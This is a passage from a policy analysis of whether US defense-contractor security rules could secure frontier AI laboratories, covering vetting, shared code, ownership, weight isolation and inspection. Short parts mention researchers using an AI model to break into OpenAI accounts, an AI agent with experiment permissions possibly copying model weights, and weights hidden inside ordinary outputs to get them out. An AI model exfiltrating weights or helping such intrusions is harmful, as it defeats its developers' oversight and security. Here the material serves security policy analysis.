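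Metz and Mekelburg report in *OpenAI staffer accused of planting recording device in office denied bail* that Alfozan had been a permanent resident since 2020 and expected to become a citizen soon. Export controls would have treated him like an American. The contractor rules would have barred him from a clearance only until he became a citizen. After that, investigators would have had to judge him individually. They would certainly have asked about his 20 trips to Saudi Arabia in five years, but an innocent engineer with relatives there might travel just as often.

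If the allegations are true, rules for securing rooms would have been more useful than a citizenship requirement. Contractors ban personal electronics from the rooms where staff discuss the most sensitive secrets, and specialists search some of those rooms for hidden devices. A laboratory could do the same whatever its employees' citizenship. A citizenship requirement would not have stopped Edward Snowden or Harold Martin either, since both were Americans with clearances.

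### Need-to-know and shared code

AI companies have kept much of the open culture of the universities their researchers came from. Engineers read each other's code to find errors and reuse good ideas. Under a need-to-know rule, they could read only what their own task requires.

According to a Reuters report in The Indian Express, five people familiar with OpenAI said that staff had warned its leaders and board about weak security since before ChatGPT appeared in 2022. OpenAI kept most of its code in a single repository, so anyone with access could see details of sensitive projects unrelated to their own work. The repository's size and complexity may once have deterred thieves, but an AI agent can now search it quickly. Will DePue, a researcher who left in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security".

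OpenAI replied that the repository does not contain the weights or critical details of its models, and that much of its most sensitive work is kept in separate repositories with strict controls. Most of the critics are anonymous, and outsiders cannot check either account. But in August the company reportedly moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work, which suggests that the critics were at least partly right. A month earlier, three researchers from the security firm Hacktron AI said they had used an Anthropic model to break into OpenAI employees' accounts and reach the shared repository.

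A protected core would preserve most of this culture. The laboratory would restrict the weights and the few valuable training methods to people on an access list, and its other engineers could keep sharing code. The laboratory would still have to keep the list accurate, which some ordinary contractors fail to do despite years of practice.

The whole-company design would require the laboratory to divide up everything, including tools that all its teams use. An engineer who found a fault in one project might be unable to check whether another project had it too. The laboratory would probably progress more slowly, and it might have more security flaws, because fewer people would read each piece of code.

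### Vetting without a clearance

Khawam and Schnabel want to decide how thoroughly to check employees by what they can reach. Their model is the technology control plan, which companies under foreign ownership already use for staff who are not citizens. They suggest three levels of checking:

- Most employees would need only a check of their immigration status and of government lists of restricted people.
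- Those who query unreleased models, or test whether a model can help with weapons or hacking, would also face questions about travel, business ties and continuing contacts in certain countries.
- The few who could copy the weights or switch off a model's safeguards would face much the same questions as applicants for a government clearance, followed by continuous vetting.

Khawam and Schnabel also want laboratories to record employees' prompts to a model and its outputs. An ordinary contractor can log who opened a secret file, but a model can produce sensitive information that was never in a file.

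Khawam and Schnabel's plan would keep many foreign researchers at work, but it would help Chinese researchers least. The licence exceptions that cover nationals of partner countries for controlled technology have no equivalent for Chinese nationals, so the laboratory would have to apply for a licence for each person. American arms-export rules are stricter still, with a policy of denying such licences for China. The two therefore expect laboratories to keep some employees out of weapons-related tests but let them use the models for other work.

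Federal law generally forbids a laboratory to prefer citizens over permanent residents in hiring unless a law, a regulation or a government contract requires it. California law requires an employer that hires an outside firm to investigate someone's background to disclose what the inquiry covers, get the person's written permission and let them request a copy of the report. A witness told the Senate that these duties can prevent checks for foreign influence, because a company should not show a counterintelligence assessment to the person it is about.

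Khawam and Schnabel suggest that the government keep the sensitive information and send the laboratory only a recommendation. That would protect the government's sources, but it could put a rejected researcher in much the same position as William Greene, who could not read the reports against him. Contractor employees now get a hearing, but a researcher rejected after an informal recommendation to a private company would not, unless Congress or an agency created one.

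*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways the government could help laboratories vet staff. It could extend its clearance process to researchers in sensitive jobs, or it could run selected checks, such as a search for links to foreign intelligence, without issuing a clearance. The second approach would be much easier for a laboratory without a classified contract, but formal clearances could give the laboratory's security staff access to classified intelligence about the people trying to steal from it.

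Gekker and colleagues based their priorities on the views of more than 20 leaders and experts. They ranked better background checks tenth for cost-effectiveness and outside the top ten for importance. They also warn that excessive restrictions can slow research and make a laboratory less attractive to talented people.

### Anthropic's investors

Anthropic had to describe its stock when it went public in November 2026, so it can serve as an example of how the ownership rules might work. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a trust whose members have no financial interest in the company elects a majority of the board. The co-founders hold 50.1 percent of the votes for the other directors through a single special share. The holders of its Class N shares, which normally carry no votes, are mainly strategic business partners.

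Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO* put Amazon's stake after the offering at about 14.7 percent and Alphabet's at 13.7 percent. Both companies are American. Anthropic did not have to name investors with less than 5 percent unless they were selling shares in the offering. GIC, a fund owned by the government of Singapore, is one known foreign investor and has reportedly invested more than $4.5 billion.

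The 5 percent threshold on the contractor program's certificate applies to each class of stock, so a shareholder can reach it with less than 5 percent of the company. If Amazon and Alphabet hold only Class N shares, the ordinary voting stock is at most about 72 percent of the company's value. Five percent of that stock would be about 3.6 percent of the company, worth some $50 billion at the $1.4 trillion valuation expected before the listing. GIC first invested in 2025, and its investment would have had to grow elevenfold to reach that amount, so GIC is probably below the threshold.

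GIC's holding would therefore require a board resolution at most. No foreign investor can elect a director against the founders' votes. If a private agreement gave such an investor a board seat, Anthropic would probably need a security control agreement, as BETA Technologies did with its small Qatari shareholder.

The trust deserves more attention from DCSA than GIC does. The laboratory would have to state on the certificate whether any foreign person can choose its directors, and the trustees choose most of them. DCSA might want a trustee who was a foreign citizen to give up the vote or the seat, even though the trustee would have no financial stake. It could also require American trustees to obtain clearances or agree to be excluded from classified information. An excluded trustee would still help choose the directors but could not examine classified work for danger, which would weaken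 the trust as a safety check.

Anthropic would also have to disclose its contracts with foreign persons, and probably its foreign revenue, since it sells AI worldwide. Every large laboratory would be in a similar position, so DCSA would learn little from a yes answer. It would have to look for large customers or suppliers that could put pressure on a particular company.

Ownership would matter equally under both designs, because DCSA judges the firm that receives the clearance. A laboratory could create a cleared subsidiary with its own board, as BAE Systems has done. But if the subsidiary held the model weights, the parent's income would depend on a company whose secrets the parent's directors could not see.

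### Isolated weights and a public service

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report, divides protection into five levels according to the attacker it should stop:

1. amateurs;
2. professional hackers who look for easy targets and make a limited effort;
3. criminal gangs and insiders;
4. the routine operations of the most capable intelligence services;
5. those services' highest-priority operations, with very large budgets and years to prepare.

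Gekker and colleagues think a laboratory could use its own money to reach the third level in about a year and the fourth in two to three years. They think the fifth would take five years or more, even with help from the national security agencies. Their estimate comes from people who work on AI security, some of whom sell security services. No laboratory has reached the fifth level, so the estimate for it is untested.

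The top level requires buildings at secure sites, with computers that are not connected to outside networks. It also requires counterintelligence officers who can detect attempts to recruit staff, and a company cannot provide those officers by itself. A laboratory has little commercial reason to pay for this, because each extra layer of protection costs more and much of the benefit goes to the rest of the country.

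A public AI service cannot run on computers with no outside connection, because a machine that holds the model's weights must receive each customer's question and send back an answer. A busy service needs copies of the weights in many data centers, and each copy means more technicians, suppliers and entrances to secure. An ordinary contractor could lose its clearance for connecting a classified computer to the internet, but a commercial laboratory needs such a connection to sell its service.

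A limit on outgoing data would help protect the weights only if the service were small. Suppose the weights take up 2 terabytes, and one site sends 200 bytes of text a second to each of 10,000 customers at a time. That is 2 megabytes a second, so the site's ordinary answers would equal the weights in size in less than 12 days. A thief who controlled the machines could try to disguise pieces of the weights as answers. The laboratory might notice the strange traffic, but it could not set a limit low enough to rule out the theft without cutting off its customers.

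The conflict disappears when the users are also on the isolated network, as they are with the Pentagon's copies. A laboratory could also keep a new model isolated during training and testing, then move it to connected machines at release. That would protect the model while no competitor or foreign government had anything similar, but not afterwards.

Special hardware could protect a model after release. Confidential computing keeps data encrypted except inside a protected part of a chip, so a technician who copied the memory could not read it. Gekker and colleagues ranked confidential computing fourth in importance and a tamper-resistant module for storing weights eighth. Both would protect the model at the chip rather than at the building. The contractor program has long experience with isolated networks but very little with this approach. A flaw in the chip could also expose every copy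 at once.

The contractor rules vet people and firms, but they have no way to vet an AI agent that works on the same files.

### Who would inspect a laboratory

DCSA had 329 industrial security field staff in 2025, and they completed about half of the inspections that were due. A few more companies would add little to that workload. But resident teams of ten at six laboratories would require 60 inspectors, more than a sixth of the current field staff.

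Resident teams would make sense because a laboratory can change its systems completely between annual visits. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission already stations inspectors at power reactors. But DCSA would struggle to fill the posts. Its representatives know how to check safes, access lists and classified networks. An inspector at a laboratory would also have to understand how engineers move model weights between thousands of chips, and judge whether an AI agent with permission to run experiments could copy the weights. Gekker and colleagues describe people who know both machine learning and cybersecurity as scarce and concentrated in a few places. The ordinary federal pay scale stops a little below $200,000 a year, and laboratories can pay experienced engineers several times as much.

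Other agencies have some of the missing skills. The NSA knows how foreign services break into networks, and the Commerce Department's AI center knows how to test models, though its budget is small. Private firms could do part of the work, but many depend on the laboratories for business. Gekker and two of his coauthors work for one such firm, Irregular, which would benefit if governments adopted the paper's proposals on auditing. For this reason, RAND had independent reviewers check the paper.

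The inspectors would also need a standard to inspect against. Gekker and colleagues list specifications for the most demanding security tests second among their cost-effective measures, but nobody has agreed on any yet. Without them, a laboratory could pass every test its own consultant designed and still be vulnerable to a foreign intelligence service.

### A laboratory of 3,000 people

The hypothetical laboratory makes it possible to estimate how many people each design would exclude. The estimate rests on these assumptions:

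- 40 percent of the 200 core staff and 25 percent of the other employees are not citizens.
- The 50 people on the intelligence project already have clearances and work outside the core.
- 5 percent of the other citizens refuse to apply for a clearance.
- DCSA turns down 2 percent of applicants, in line with the 98 percent success rate that the head of the Pentagon's hearings office reported.
- Core staff need Top Secret clearances, everyone else needs Secret, and no one receives the exception for non-citizens.

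| | Protected core | Whole company |
|---|---|---|
| People who need a clearance | 200 | 3,000 |
| Not citizens | 80 | 780 |
| Citizens who refuse to apply | 6 | 109 |
| Applicants turned down | 2 | 41 |
| People with a clearance at the end | 112 | 2,070 |

Under the protected core design, 88 people lose access to the weights and methods, but they can move to other jobs in the company. If a quarter of them resign instead, the laboratory loses 22 employees. Under the whole-company design, all 930 people without a clearance have to leave.

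In both columns, the citizenship rule excludes far more people than vetting does. The laboratory would keep 149 of its 200 core staff if 20 percent were non-citizens, and 74 if 60 percent were. Khawam and Schnabel's individual checks would exclude fewer people. If the checks rejected one non-citizen in ten, the laboratory would keep 184 core staff. That rate is a guess, and it would be too low if many of the 80 non-citizens were Chinese nationals.

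The clearances themselves would be cheap. At DCSA's 2026 prices, the core's 114 investigations would cost about $670,000, and the whole company's 2,061 would cost about $1.6 million. Either set would add less than half a percent to the agency's yearly caseload.

The delay would be a much larger burden. A Top Secret case takes 243 days on average, or about eight months. If the 114 applicants had to stop work on the model while they waited, the laboratory would lose about 76 person-years of work. According to the IAPS estimate cited earlier, China's developers are only seven or eight months behind the American frontier, so the wait could use up the whole American lead. Preliminary approval would shorten the wait for most people. Accrediting a secure facility can take more than a year, so the buildings could take longer to approve than the staff.

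The 80 non-citizens in the core already know how the laboratory trains its models. A citizenship rule meant to protect that knowledge could help spread it, because some of the people it excludes could take what they know to a competitor abroad. The government could reduce this risk by applying the rule only to new recruits and letting current staff stay under closer supervision.

### Which rules would transfer

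Several contractor rules would need little change. A laboratory could appoint a senior official accountable for security and a security officer whom managers cannot easily remove. Employees with access to the weights could report foreign travel and approaches from foreign officials. The rules for excluding passive foreign shareholders would also work, because Anthropic's known foreign investors have little power over its board. Any vetting system that can end a career should include a right to a hearing, even for employees who never sign up for government work.

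Other rules would need substantial changes. A citizenship test would remove too many people who build the models, so the government would have to judge non-citizens individually and let current staff keep working while it investigates them. Inspectors would need to stay on site and follow changes to the systems. Someone would also have to write down what is secret. A contractor gets that guidance from the agency that buys its work, but no agency buys a laboratory's commercial model in the same way. Without a written definition, managers might restrict too little to save money, or too much to hide mistakes.

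Requiring every employee to hold a clearance would not work at a laboratory that recruits worldwide, unless the government were willing to make the company much smaller and slower. Under either design, selling the model would break the ban on connecting secret computers to the internet. Officials would have to choose between selling the strongest models to the public and giving their weights the protection of a classified network.
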